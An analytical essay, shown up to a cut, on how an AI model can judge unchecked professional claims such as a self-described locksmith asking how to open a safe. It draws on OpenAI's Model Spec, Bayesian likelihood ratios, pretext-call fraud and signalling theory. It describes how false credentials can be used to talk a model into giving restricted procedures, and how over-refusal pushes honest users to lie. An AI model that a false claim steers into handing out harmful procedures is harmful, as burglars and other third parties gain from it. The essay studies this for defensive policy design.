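# Fit between a claimed profession and a request as evidence of honesty

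## What a claimed profession tells an AI model, and what it leaves open

People who use AI chat assistants often mention what they do for a living. A nurse asking about drug interactions, for example, might begin with "I'm a nurse". The large language model that answers works from text, so it can't look at a licence or ring an employer. People in a similar position can usually find out more. A trade supplier can ask for a card before selling a restricted tool, and a pharmacist who doubts a prescription can phone the surgery. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the assistant has only what it can observe in the interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation, what the user intends, or what will happen to the answer afterwards.

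A *credential claim* is a user's statement, in the conversation, that they hold a profession or professional role, when nobody has checked it outside the conversation. This excludes claims that have been checked elsewhere, which are easier for the model to judge. For example, a developer might build a tool for a locksmiths' association, admit only members who have proved their standing, and tell the model so in the tool's instructions. A *genuine practitioner* is a user whose credential claim is true, and a *false claimant* is one whose claim is untrue, whatever the motive.

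A false claim about a profession would often do little harm to anyone but the user. In the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who claims to be a short, balding computer science professor and asks the model to make fun of them. OpenAI's approved reply includes a joke about the inverse Ackermann function, which computer scientists know for growing extremely slowly. If the user were really a dentist, the only harm would be that the joke fell flat. In another example, a user on a video call asks how to use a chainsaw, and OpenAI has the model assume the user is a beginner because nothing earlier in the conversation suggests otherwise. A user who falsely claimed to be a tree surgeon at that point would mostly endanger themselves.

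A claimed profession, such as locksmith, becomes a problem when it leads the model to give information it might otherwise withhold.

### The locksmith and the safe

Suppose a user writes that they are a locksmith, that a customer has lost the combination to a home safe of a certain make and model, and that they want to know how to open it. There is no earlier conversation, and nothing in the wording is odd. Locksmiths do get calls like this. But a burglar with a stolen safe could send the same message, word for word, and so could an owner who would rather not pay a locksmith or a novelist researching a scene.

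Possible answers range from general information to a full procedure for that particular model. The general information might be that many manufacturers will recover a lost combination for an owner who can supply the serial number and proof of ownership, and that a specialist technician can often help when the manufacturer can't. Hardly anyone would object to sharing this, but answers closer to the full procedure are harder to judge.

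### Three propositions that come apart

In deciding how to answer, it is easy to run three propositions together:

- The claim is true: the user is a locksmith.
- The purpose is harmless: the user wants the safe open for someone with a right to what is in it.
- The answer is appropriate: the model should give this reply to this message.

Two tempting inferences can go wrong at every step. One is that the user is a locksmith, so the job is honest, so the model should answer. The other is that the user is not a locksmith, so the user is a thief, so the model should refuse.

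A real locksmith can plan a burglary. Say he fitted the locks at a house last month, noticed the safe in the study, and knows that the owners leave for Portugal on Friday. He has the vocabulary of the trade and asks the right sort of question, so a model could confirm that he is a locksmith without learning anything about his plan. His profession is still some evidence of good intent, because most locksmiths who ask how to open a safe presumably have a customer waiting, and a locksmith convicted of theft stands to lose his livelihood. But this locksmith is an exception. Even an honest locksmith may be asking on behalf of someone with no right to open the safe, such as the owner's estranged brother posing as a customer.

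In the reverse case, the claim is false but the person is harmless. A woman who has just watched a heist film wants to know whether any of it was realistic, and she says she is a locksmith because she expects a plain question to earn her a lecture. Someone else has lost the combination to their own safe and supposes that the model will talk more freely to a professional. Catching either lie shows that the person is not a locksmith, but it shows much less about whether they are a thief, because people with harmless purposes also have reasons to tell this lie. One of those reasons is over-refusal, a model's refusal of a legitimate request. The more often models turn away people with ordinary questions, the more of those people will find it worthwhile to invent a job, and the less a false claim will reveal about anyone's purpose.

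Some true claims make no difference to the reply. If the locksmith asks only whether the manufacturer can help with a lost combination, anyone can be told the answer, because owners can't use a recovery service they don't know about. The model should give the locksmith, the film-goer and the burglar the same reply, so it would gain nothing by working out which of them is writing.

An answer can also be inappropriate when the user's aim is decent. In one of OpenAI's examples, in which the user claims no profession, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model declines to help with the signature and offers other ways to pursue the claim, such as appealing the insurer's decision. Proof that the user was honest about the claim would not change this, because the objection is to the forgery.

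Whether the user is a locksmith and whether the purpose is harmless are facts about one person, but the model has to judge whether an answer is appropriate without knowing who is asking. People who send the same message, with nothing else to tell them apart, will get more or less the same reply, so the model is in effect choosing what to tell all the working locksmiths, film-goers, forgetful owners and burglars who send it. Answering can therefore be the right choice, and refusing the wrong one, even when this particular sender turns out to be a burglar.

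### What the conversation can show

The model can't check the claim, but the conversation may still hold evidence about it. A *cue* is any feature of the conversation that might be more or less common among genuine practitioners than among false claimants. *Fit* is the degree to which a request is one that people in the stated profession would make in their work. The question about the safe fits a locksmith well but would barely fit a self-described florist, even though florists may own safes.

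Five cues come up again and again:

- Working locksmiths tend to use the trade's own vocabulary for locks, parts and jobs, and to use it correctly.
- The type of question matters, since practitioners mostly ask about what their work leaves them unsure of and seldom about what an apprentice learns in the first month.
- A request can exceed the job, as when someone with a customer's safe to open also wants to know how to keep the neighbours from hearing.
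- Timing may count, because a profession that appears in the first message has a different history from one that appears only after the model has refused.
- Answers to test questions may separate people who know the trade from people who don't.

Most of these cues bear on whether the claim is true, and only indirectly on the purpose of the request. A request that exceeds the job is a partial exception, since silence is most useful to someone who has no right to be in the house. How much any cue should change a model's belief also depends on how common false claims are.

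### How OpenAI's Model Spec treats an unchecked role

In OpenAI's published policy for its models, the Model Spec, the relevant rule is "Assume best intentions". *Introducing the Model Spec*, which announced the first version in May 2024, lists it as a default behaviour. By the edition of 27 October 2025, the rule had "root" authority, the Spec's highest level, which neither developers nor users can override.

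Under that rule, OpenAI wants the model to assume that users have roughly the goals of an average, reasonable person, and to read their requests helpfully and with positive intent. If some reasonable readings of a request are acceptable and others are not, the model should go by the acceptable ones and not judge the user. For instance, if someone types only "legal insider trading", the model should explain how company insiders may lawfully trade their own firm's shares.

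The example closest to the locksmith is a user who says they run a small retail store and asks which popular shoplifting methods to look out for. OpenAI approves a reply that lists common methods without detailed instructions for carrying them out, and it marks a flat refusal as a violation. The model should refuse if the user instead asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting. OpenAI acknowledges that a thief could use the deterrence tips, which it calls "not ideal", but it thinks it impractical to withhold all knowledge that has some conceivable bad use. It classes such use as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior", which its Usage Policies cover and for which it can act against the user's account.

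In the example, the model does not try to find out whether the user owns a shop. OpenAI leaves the truth of the claim open, assumes a harmless purpose, and concentrates on what the answer should contain. The stated role explains why someone would ask, and it favours a reply about recognising theft, which is what a shopkeeper needs. Someone who lied about the role would learn roughly what new shop assistants are told in their first week.

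The presumption of good intent has limits, and claiming a credential does not change them. OpenAI forbids giving a precise recipe for methamphetamine in any context, so a user who claims to be a chemist gets the same general overview as everyone else. A stated bad purpose, however, does change the response. A user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb one metre in radius should get the number, with a short safety note. A user who says they are building the bomb and want to buy enough explosive should be refused, even though the formula is taught in school. OpenAI's reason is that helping would implicitly endorse the plan. The stated purpose is also more credible than a claimed profession, because far more people have a motive to invent a respectable job than to invent a crime.

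OpenAI also says that when the user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should typically comply, and should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. In a broader note beside the bomb example, OpenAI says the model shouldn't ask questions to determine whether to refuse or comply. Read literally, that would also stop a model from quizzing a self-described locksmith about locks.

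In one place OpenAI does reason about people who lie about themselves. A user gives his age, mentions two young daughters, says which candidate he favours and asks the model to change his mind. OpenAI permits general arguments for the other side but no persuasion tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get round the ban on targeted political manipulation by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. The man may well be telling the truth, but OpenAI chose the reply with everyone who could send the same message in mind, and decided that for this kind of request a self-description shouldn't get a user tailored persuasion.

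OpenAI has since revised the text. Its *Model Release Notes* record updates in December 2025 and August 2026, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform the model's view of what people intend. That gives cues a more explicit place than a bare presumption of good intent does. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and in practice, so the October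 2025 wording is still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach. Both versions are partly a target, since OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and how models actually respond to claimed professions is a separate question.

Mowshowitz complained that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The much older shopkeeper example has a similar weakness. A shopkeeper needs to recognise a theft, not commit one, so an honest user loses almost nothing if the reply leaves out the operational detail. A locksmith, however, needs to do the same thing a burglar wants to do. For information with both harmful and legitimate uses, the October 2025 text calls for neutral facts without step-by-step instructions that could amplify the risk. If that rule covers the safe, the model should give the general answer and withhold the procedure.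 That would be enough for the film-goer and the novelist, but it would tell a working locksmith little new. If the rule doesn't cover the safe, because opening one for its owner is lawful and routine, then "Assume best intentions" favours giving the full procedure, to the burglar as much as to the locksmith. The truth of the credential claim matters most here, and the shopkeeper example doesn't help a model assess it.

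## Likelihood ratios and base rates

Suppose the message about the safe uses locksmiths' vocabulary, and uses it correctly. That is some reason to believe that the user is a locksmith, but how good a reason depends on who else writes like that. If anyone who has watched a few lock-picking videos can do it, the vocabulary counts for little, however fluent the message sounds. It also depends on how many of the people who send such messages are lying. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines the two quantities. In its odds form:

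posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3:1. The *prior odds* are the odds that the claim is true before anyone looks at the cue. They come from the *base rate*, the share of genuine practitioners among all the people who would send this message with this claim. The *likelihood ratio* is how often genuine practitioners show the cue, divided by how often false claimants show it. The *posterior odds* are the odds after taking the cue into account.

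Doctors use the same formula to interpret tests. According to Unbound Medicine's reference page *ODDS-LIKELIHOOD RATIOS*, a clinician estimates the "pretest odds" that a patient has a disease and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the test result to get the "posttest odds". When someone claims to be a locksmith, actually being one corresponds to having the disease, and a feature of the message corresponds to the test result.

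A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing. It isn't always obvious which side of 1 a cue falls on. Ross Anderson, in the third edition of *Security Engineering*, a textbook on protecting systems against misuse, writes that bogus landlords often send prospective tenants reference letters or copies of their ID, and that genuine landlords never do. To a tenant the letter looks reassuring, but its likelihood ratio is far below 1. (If "never" were literally true, the ratio would be zero, and no later evidence could restore the landlord's credibility, because zero times anything is zero. Some honest landlord has surely sent a reference letter, so a small number is safer.)

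### The locksmith in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Imagine that 1,000 people each tell a chatbot they are a locksmith and ask how to open a customer's safe. 600 of them are locksmiths and 400 are not, so the prior odds that any one of them is a locksmith are 3:2.

Suppose 70% of the locksmiths and 35% of the false claimants use trade vocabulary. The likelihood ratio is 70/35, or 2. Multiplying the prior odds of 3:2 by 2 gives 3:1, so a user who writes this way has a 75% probability of being a locksmith. This happens to be close to the 70% of locksmiths who use the vocabulary, but it also depends on the prior odds and on how many false claimants use it. If 70% of the false claimants used it too, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 60%.

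Suppose the user also asks how to open the safe without leaving marks. Some locksmiths would ask this because customers like to keep their safes in good condition, but a burglar who wants to delay discovery has a stronger reason to ask. If 5% of locksmiths and 25% of false claimants ask, the likelihood ratio is 0.2, which lowers the odds that the user is a locksmith from 3:1 to 3:5 and the probability to 37.5%.

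Some people find this easier to follow as a count. *The structure/logic of the Likelihood-Ratio-based formulae* (2025), a manuscript by a long-serving tutor of medical students at McGill University, explains the formula in words and pictures instead of algebra. For the locksmith, a table will do:

| People who claim to be locksmiths and ask about the safe | Locksmiths | False claimants | Share who are locksmiths |
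|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Those who use trade vocabulary | 420 | 140 | 75% |
| Those who use it and ask to leave no marks | 21 | 35 | 37.5% |

The absence of a cue is also evidence and has its own likelihood ratio. Harvard's *Bayes Theorem with Odds and LR's*, a teaching video about patients with tick bites and suspected Lyme disease, uses one likelihood ratio for a positive test and another for a negative one. In the locksmith example, 30% of locksmiths and 65% of false claimants write in plain language, so a plainly worded message has a ratio of about 0.46 and lowers the probability from 60% to 41%. Not asking about marks has a ratio of 95/75, which raises the probability for a fluent user only from 75% to 79%, because most people of either kind don't ask.

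A cue can lose its value as evidence when false claimants learn to imitate it. Suppose they begin to get their wording from a chatbot or a trade forum, and 70% of them now use the vocabulary, the same share as real locksmiths. The likelihood ratio for the vocabulary falls to 1. For the same message, including the request to leave no marks, the odds that the user is a locksmith are now 3:2 × 1 × 0.2, or 3:10, which is a probability of about 23%. Locksmiths write as they did before, but their vocabulary no longer distinguishes them from false claimants. Learning the vocabulary helps a false claimant only if using it is rewarded, so the ratios tend to shift once models start to rely on a cue.

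### Which base rate to use

Taking the base rate from the share of locksmiths in the population would make almost every claim look false. In an invented city of 100,000 adults, 20 of whom are locksmiths, the population odds are 1 to 4,999. Multiplying these odds by the ratio of 2 for vocabulary gives a probability of 0.04% that a fluent user who claims to be a locksmith is one.

Relying on the population figure alone ignores that locksmiths are far more likely than other people to send this message. Suppose that 20 of 100,000 adults are locksmiths, and that over a year three of them tell a chatbot their trade and ask about a customer's safe, while two of the other 99,980 adults do so falsely. The odds that a sender is a locksmith are then 3:2. Multiplying the population odds by the likelihood ratio gives the same result. About 15% of locksmiths sent the message, compared with one in 50,000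 other adults, so the likelihood ratio is roughly 7,500. The population odds are 1/4,999, and 7,500 times 1/4,999 is about 1.5.

So the claim and the question together can be very strong evidence compared with knowing nothing about a person. The 3:2 already includes that evidence, so a model that starts from there shouldn't count it again because a locksmith would ask that question. If "this message" meant every word of it, the base rate would also include the vocabulary and the request about marks, and no cues would remain to add. In practice it is easier to start from a rough description, such as "says they are a locksmith and asks how to open a customer's safe", and treat the remaining details as cues. Unbound Medicine likewise has the clinician set the pretest odds from all the clinical information available before the test, so the odds for a patient who has come in with chest pain already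 differ from those for a random member of the public.

The base rate can also differ from one place to another. Anderson cites a 2006 finding by Ben Edelman that 2.73% of the companies ranked top in a web search were bad, compared with 4.44% of the companies in the adverts alongside. Similarly, locksmiths would presumably make up a larger share of the users of a chatbot on a lock manufacturer's trade website than of a general assistant's users.

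A model's own conduct can also change the base rate. If a model refuses so many plain questions about safes that twice as many people pose as locksmiths, the prior odds fall from 3:2 to 3:4. The probability that a fluent user is a locksmith then falls from 75% to 60%, even if vocabulary is as good a cue as before.

### A health authority that called back

There are few measured rates of false professional claims, because measuring one means checking every claim, including those that sound fine. One English health authority partly did this in the 1990s. Health authorities bought medical care for the people of a district, and private detectives used to phone them, posing as medical staff, to get information about patients. In the first edition of *Security Engineering*, Anderson gives an example in which a "Dr. Burnett" from the cardiology department of a hospital in Hastings says that a patient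 has just arrived in a coma with an odd heart rhythm, and asks whether anything in the record is relevant. The caller uses the right vocabulary, asks a question a cardiologist might well ask, and describes an emergency that would explain the hurry.

The British Medical Association had asked Anderson to write guidelines for handling such calls. *NHS Systems Fail to Protect Patient Confidentiality*, a press release from FIPR, a think-tank that Anderson chaired, lists the steps. Staff should log the request, get a clinician to approve it, and then ring back on a number from the health service directory, because an accomplice could answer a number supplied by the caller. On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Anderson identifies the authority as North Yorkshire and reports that its staff, once trained to follow the guidelines, found 30 false-pretext calls a week.

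Extrapolating to the whole country, FIPR estimated that investigators posing as doctors or administrators made more than 200,000 attempts a year, and said that most succeeded. Anderson later put the figure at 6,000 a week, or 300,000 a year, which is roughly 30 a week for each of the 200 or so authorities that then existed. Both estimates depend on the other authorities being like North Yorkshire, which nobody had tested.

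However, the figure of 30 counts only false calls, and a base rate also needs the number of genuine ones. If the authority took 60 such calls a week, half the callers were lying and the prior odds that a caller was genuine were 1:1. If it took 3,000, the odds were 99:1, and a clerk should have trusted "Dr. Burnett" far more. The trial does show that false claims can be frequent and can go unnoticed for years when a claimed role unlocks something valuable and nobody checks. It would be a stretch to apply the number to chatbots, because the callers included people who made their living from these calls, and they wanted the records of particular patients.

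According to Light Blue Touchpaper, when the doctors' association asked the Chief Medical Officer to extend the procedure nationally, he was furious at the interference, and the authority was ordered to end the trial. Anderson writes that the problem took more than a decade to get "sort-of fixed", and that the real fix came when administrators stopped answering the phone. That presumably stopped many of the detectives, but it also kept every genuine doctor who rang from getting through.

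Other figures that look like base rates measure something else. Anderson recounts that in 2007 auditors phoned 102 employees of the US tax service, asked for their user IDs and told them to change their passwords to one the auditors knew. Sixty-two did so. This shows how often a false pretext works, but it can't show how common false pretexts are, because every pretext in the audit was false by design. Lie-detection experiments have a related limitation, since the experimenters usually decide how many of the statements are lies. Digital Health's *Patient information easily obtained by phone* reports on a team of doctors who rang family practices to see whether they could get patients' details. More than a third of the practices made no checks, and a practice that never checks can't count the false callers it has helped.

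A company that runs a chatbot could use the same method. It might ask a random sample of users who claim a licensed profession to prove it outside the conversation, and record how many it asked and how many produced a licence. Some genuine practitioners would decline for privacy reasons, and false claimants would presumably decline more often, so the share of those asked who produced a licence would set a lower limit on the base rate.

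### Cues with a common source

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two cues is valid only if the cues are independent within each group. For example, locksmiths who use trade vocabulary must be no more likely than other locksmiths to show the second cue, and the same must hold among false claimants. Otherwise, multiplying counts some of the evidence twice.

The second cue could be a confident tone. If it is as common as the vocabulary, used by 70% of locksmiths and 35% of false claimants (again, invented numbers), each cue has a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the prior odds of 3:2 by both ratios gives 6:1, or an 86% probability that the person is a locksmith.

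But suppose everyone who shows either cue had a chatbot draft the message, and the drafts always contain both. Then 70% of locksmiths and 35% of false claimants show both cues. The ratio for the pair is 2 and the probability is 75%, the same as for vocabulary alone. The tone adds no evidence beyond the vocabulary because the same draft supplied both.

A confident tone can even count slightly against a fluent user, although on its own it would count in their favour. Suppose only the false claimants use drafts, while locksmiths know the words from their work and are confident or hesitant regardless of vocabulary. Then 49% of locksmiths show both cues (70% of 70%), against 35% of false claimants, so the ratio for the pair is 1.4 and the probability that the user is a locksmith is 68%. The tone counts against the user because every fluent false claimant sounds confident, while only 70% of fluent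 locksmiths do.

The correct calculation multiplies the ratio for the first cue by the ratio for the second *among people who have already shown the first*. The same applies to the request to leave no marks. The calculation that ended at 37.5% assumed that 25% of the fluent false claimants would make this request. If the fluent ones include more of the serious burglars, that figure might be 35%, which would lower the probability to 30%. When a model can't estimate such a figure, it is safer to treat cues that could easily have come from one source, such as five technical terms in one paragraph, as a single cue.

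### How likely is likely enough

The calculations so far concern whether the user is a locksmith. The decision to give the full procedure depends on how likely the user's purpose is to be harmless and on what is at stake.

Let *p* be the probability that the user's purpose is harmless. Let *B* be what a harmless user gains from the full answer, and *H* the harm that a harmful user does with it, both compared with what would happen if the model gave only general advice. On average, the full answer produces a benefit of *pB* and a harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. The model should give it when

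*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

Adding *pH* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *H*, and so

*p* > *H*/(*B* + *H*)

If a burglar would do four times as much harm as a harmless user would gain, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. Equivalently, the odds that the purpose is harmless must exceed *H*/*B*, which here is 4:1.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, used the same kind of reasoning to work out when a doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis should treat a patient. When a test is available but carries its own risks, there are two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the higher one, and test only in between. A model deciding whether to question a user who claims to be a locksmith is in a similar position. If no answer would change the model's reply, the question only wastes the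 user's time.

The threshold applies to the probability that the user's purpose is harmless, which has to be calculated from the probability that the claim is true. Suppose that 98% of the locksmiths who ask about the safe have a harmless purpose, and that 80% of the people who falsely claim to be locksmiths do too, since these include film-goers, novelists and people locked out of their own safes. A fluent user has a 75% chance of being a locksmith, so the chance of a harmless purpose is 0.75 × 98% + 0.25 × 80%, or 93.5%, which is well above a threshold of 80%.

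A request to leave no marks is direct evidence about the user's purpose, as well as about whether the user is a locksmith, so the 98% and 80% no longer apply. If 95% of the locksmiths who make this request have a harmless purpose, but only 40% of the false claimants who make it do, the chance of a harmless purpose is about 61%. The model should then keep to general advice, even though the purpose is still probably harmless.

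The claim is worth assessing only when *H* is between 4 and 49 times *B*, because only then can its truth affect the decision. If the model learned that the user who hasn't mentioned marks was lying, the chance of a harmless purpose would be 80%, or odds of 4:1, so it should answer even a known liar when *H* is less than four times *B*. If it learned that this user was a locksmith, the chance would be 98%, or 49:1, so it should refuse even a proven locksmith when *H* is more than 49 times *B*.

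Asking whether the manufacturer can recover a lost combination falls far below the lower limit, because a burglar gains almost nothing from the answer. Suppose instead that a self-described chemist asks how to make a nerve agent, and the possible harm is a million times what an honest chemist would gain. The odds of a harmless purpose would have to exceed a million to one to justify answering. Even a genuine licence wouldn't establish odds that high, because some chemists have made such weapons, and cues in the text are weaker evidence than a licence.

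### One reply for everyone who sends the message

The probability of 93.5% describes a group as well as one person. In the example, 560 people sent a fluent message about the safe, about 524 of them with a harmless purpose and 36 with a harmful one. They will all get much the same reply, so the total benefit of giving the procedure is 524 × *B* and the total harm is 36 × *H*. Answering does more good than harm as long as *H* is less than about 14 times *B*, which is the same threshold as before.

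The estimates already allow for some burglaries by the 36, but a surprising number would suggest that the estimates were wrong.

Answering some copies of the message and refusing others at random wouldn't help. If the model refused half the time, a burglar who sent the message five times in fresh conversations would have a 97% chance of getting the procedure, while a busy locksmith might give up after the first refusal. A developer also has to consider similar messages together, because someone with a harmful purpose needs only one wording that works.

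Counting people can understate the harm when the answer can spread. A harmful user who posts the procedure online passes it to others who never spoke to the model, and *H* should include what they do with it. If the procedure is already in a manual that anyone can download, both *B* and *H* shrink, and the decision depends on which shrinks more. The method also assumes that benefits to some people can make up for harms to others. Someone who thinks it worse to assist a burglar than to fail a locksmith can raise *H*. But someone who holds that nobody may knowingly risk assisting a burglary, whatever the benefit to others, will reject the calculation.

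### Doing without measured numbers

Almost none of these numbers are known, so a model's estimate of a 37.5% chance that its user is a locksmith would be more precise than the evidence allows. Rough ranges can still settle some cases.

Suppose the prior odds for the safe question are somewhere between 1:1 and 4:1, and the likelihood ratio for trade vocabulary is somewhere between 1.2 and 3. The probability that a fluent user is a locksmith could then be anywhere from 55% to 92%, which doesn't help much in judging whether the claim is true. But if the 98% and 80% figures for harmless purposes are about right, the chance of a harmless purpose ranges only from 90% to 97%, or from about 9:1 to 28:1 in odds. Anywhere in that range, the model should answer if *H* is five times *B* and refuse if *H* is 50 times *B*. A better estimate could change the decision only when *H* is between about 9 and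 28 times *B*.

We can also work backwards from a conclusion to the likelihood ratio it requires. Moving from prior odds of 3:2 to 95% confidence that the user is a locksmith would take a ratio of nearly 13. If 70% of locksmiths use trade vocabulary, fewer than 6% of false claimants could use it. That is very implausible given how much information about locks is online, so vocabulary alone can't justify 95% confidence, even if we don't know its exact ratio.

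The same approach can show which unknown matters most. If the prior odds stay at 3:2 and the likelihood ratio for vocabulary varies from 1 (useless) to 4, the odds of a harmless purpose run from about 10:1 to 21:1. If the ratio is fixed at 2 and the share of false claimants who are harmless varies from 50% to 95%, the odds run from about 6:1 to 35:1, a much wider range. These ranges are also invented, and someone with good reason to narrow the second could get a different result. Still, a developer with limited time would plausibly learn more by finding out why people falsely claim to be locksmiths than by measuring exactly how well vocabulary distinguishes them from real ones.

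## Cheap talk and costly signals

The calculations so far started from people who had already claimed to be locksmiths, and asked what further cues add. But the claim is also a cue, and there is a short argument that it is worthless:

- Typing "I'm a locksmith" costs nothing.
- The model can't check it.
- A burglar who is believed gets the full procedure for opening the safe, just as a locksmith does.
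- Burglars and locksmiths will therefore both make the claim, and it can't tell them apart.

Economists call a message like this *cheap talk* because it is free to send, nobody can check it, and it binds nobody. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such a message can sometimes be believed. In their example, a firm has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and doesn't know whether an applicant called Sally has high or low ability. If an able Sally would be bored in the undemanding job, and a less able Sally would struggle in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie and the firm can ask her. If instead the demanding job pays better and performance is hard to monitor, Sally wants that job whatever her ability, so the firm learns nothing when she says she is able. The firm can rely on her word only if she wants it to be believed when it is true and not when it is false.

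### A game with two kinds of user

Suppose for now that everyone who asks about the safe is either an honest locksmith or a burglar. This leaves out dishonest locksmiths and harmless liars, so a claim to be a locksmith is true exactly when the user's purpose is harmless. Each user decides whether to claim to be a locksmith, and the model replies with either the full procedure or general advice. In each cell, the first number is the user's payoff and the second is the developer's. All the numbers are invented.

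| User | Full procedure | General advice |
|---|---|---|
| Locksmith | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Burglar | 2, −4 | 0, 0 |

The harm is four times the benefit, so the threshold for giving the procedure is 80%, as before. Suppose 60% of the people who ask are locksmiths.

If only locksmiths made the claim, the model could safely act on it. But a burglar could then raise his payoff from 0 to 2 by typing three words, so burglars would make the claim too. Once everyone makes it, a claimant has a 60% chance of being a locksmith, the same as before the claim. Giving claimants the procedure would then give the developer an average payoff of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4, or −1, per user, so the model should give them all general advice. Neither the users nor the developer can do better by changing what they do. Economists call this a *pooling equilibrium*, because locksmiths and burglars send the same message.

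If 90% of the people who ask were locksmiths, the average would be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4, or 0.5, and everyone should get the procedure. In both cases the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the reply depends on the base rate instead. When the base rate is 60%, honest locksmiths lose the most from this. Each would gain 2 if they could prove their trade, and the developer would also gain.

A claim to be a locksmith can stay informative as long as it doesn't affect the model's answer. If everyone gets the same general advice, burglars have no reason to lie, and locksmiths may go on mentioning their job out of habit. The developer might then notice that most self-described locksmiths are telling the truth and have the model trust them, which would give burglars a reason to lie again.

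### Users who want to exaggerate a little

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied communication between a sender who knows something and a receiver who needs to know it before acting. They found that the sender reports only the range in which the truth lies. Farrell and Rabin explain why such a report can be credible when the sender wants to exaggerate only slightly.

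Suppose a model matches its explanations of locks to the user's skill, on a scale from 0 to 100. Users are spread evenly along the scale, and each wants an explanation 10 points above their real level. Precise claims of skill aren't credible, because a user at 40 would say 50, and if the model subtracted 10, the user would say 60. But two vague claims can work. If users below 30 call themselves beginners and the rest call themselves experienced, the model aims for the middle of each range, which is 15 for beginners and 65 for experienced users. A user at exactly 30 wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Users below 30 therefore prefer the beginner's explanation and users above 30 prefer the other, so nobody gains by lying.

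The more users want to exaggerate, the less they can convey. If each wants an explanation *b* points above their level, the dividing line falls at 50 − 2*b*. Once *b* reaches 25, everyone claims to be experienced, so the claim conveys nothing.

Some professional claims are partly believable for a similar reason. A parent who pretends to be a paediatric nurse may get a dose in milligrams per kilogram with little explanation, which is less useful to them than an answer written for parents. Parents who foresee this have a reason to be honest. The effect is probably weak in a chat, though, because the parent can ask the model to explain its answer in plain language. It also doesn't deter a burglar who claims to be a locksmith, because both want the same information.

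### Lies that cost something

Many people also dislike lying, even when it pays. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combines data from 90 studies, with 44,390 subjects in 47 countries. In a typical study, each subject rolls a die in private and reports the result, and higher numbers usually pay more. The experimenters can't tell whether any individual lied, but they know what honest reports would average. On a scale where 0 is the average payoff of an entirely honest group and 1 is the payoff if everyone reports the best result, the average was 0.234, so subjects gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the possible gain from a few cents to $50 made very little difference.

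Suppose only a quarter of the burglars in the game were willing to lie. Of 1,000 people who ask about the safe, 600 locksmiths and 100 burglars would claim to be locksmiths. A person who made the claim would have an 86% chance of being a locksmith, and the model should provide the procedure. The likelihood ratio of the claim would be 4.

That is probably too optimistic. Giving up three-quarters of the gains doesn't mean that three-quarters of the subjects were honest, and Abeler and colleagues say their data can't show how many people lied. They also left out experiments in which people could choose whether to take part after learning the rules. Someone who wants to open a stranger's safe has chosen to ask, and may not be much bothered by lying. If 80% of the burglars would lie, the chance that a claimant is a locksmith falls to 65%, and the likelihood ratio is only 1.25.

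Dislike of lying probably deters film-goers and other curious people from falsely claiming to be locksmiths more than it deters burglars, since the curious can make do with general advice. If so, this dislike makes the claim better evidence that the user is a locksmith, but it also raises the share of burglars among those who still lie.

Abeler and colleagues ran further experiments with more than 1,600 subjects, and concluded that people mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest. Subjects lied less when the experimenters could see the true result, and more when the best-paid result was common. Raising that result's true probability from 10% to 60% increased the share who lied by almost 30 percentage points. A lie may feel safer when many people could truthfully say the same thing. So people might find it easier to pose as a nurse than as a safe engineer, although these subjects were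 reporting random draws, not their jobs.

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) modelled situations where bigger lies bring larger penalties, take more effort to support with fake evidence or make the liar more uncomfortable. If these deterrents are very weak, many people make the same inflated claims and the listener learns little. If they are very strong, nearly everyone is close to truthful. In between, almost everyone exaggerates. The listener can still work out the truth about people low on the scale, but those near the top are harder to tell apart because they make the same high claims. For locksmiths, this suggests that "I'm an apprentice" is more informative than "I'm a master locksmith". It also means that a user who states their experience accurately will seem less experienced than they are, because the listener expects exaggeration.

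A company can penalize misuse by banning accounts. The burglar in the game gains 2 from the procedure. If losing his account would lower his payoff by 10, the threat of a ban deters him only if he thinks the company has more than a 20% chance of catching him. If he can replace a free account in a minute, a ban hardly matters to him. He is also hard to catch because the company sees the conversation but not the burglary.

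Because of these costs, the claim still has some value as evidence. I expect a likelihood ratio only a little above 1 for a request that burglars care about, and a higher one for requests where few people could gain by lying.

### Signals that cost a liar more

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how employers could learn about applicants whose word they can't rely on. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. The burden of reaching education level *y*, in money, time and strain, is *y* for the less productive workers and *y*/2 for the more productive ones. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else.

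A less productive worker will not get the education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, that is, if *y*\* is above 1. A more productive worker will get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, that is, if *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even if the education teaches nothing useful.

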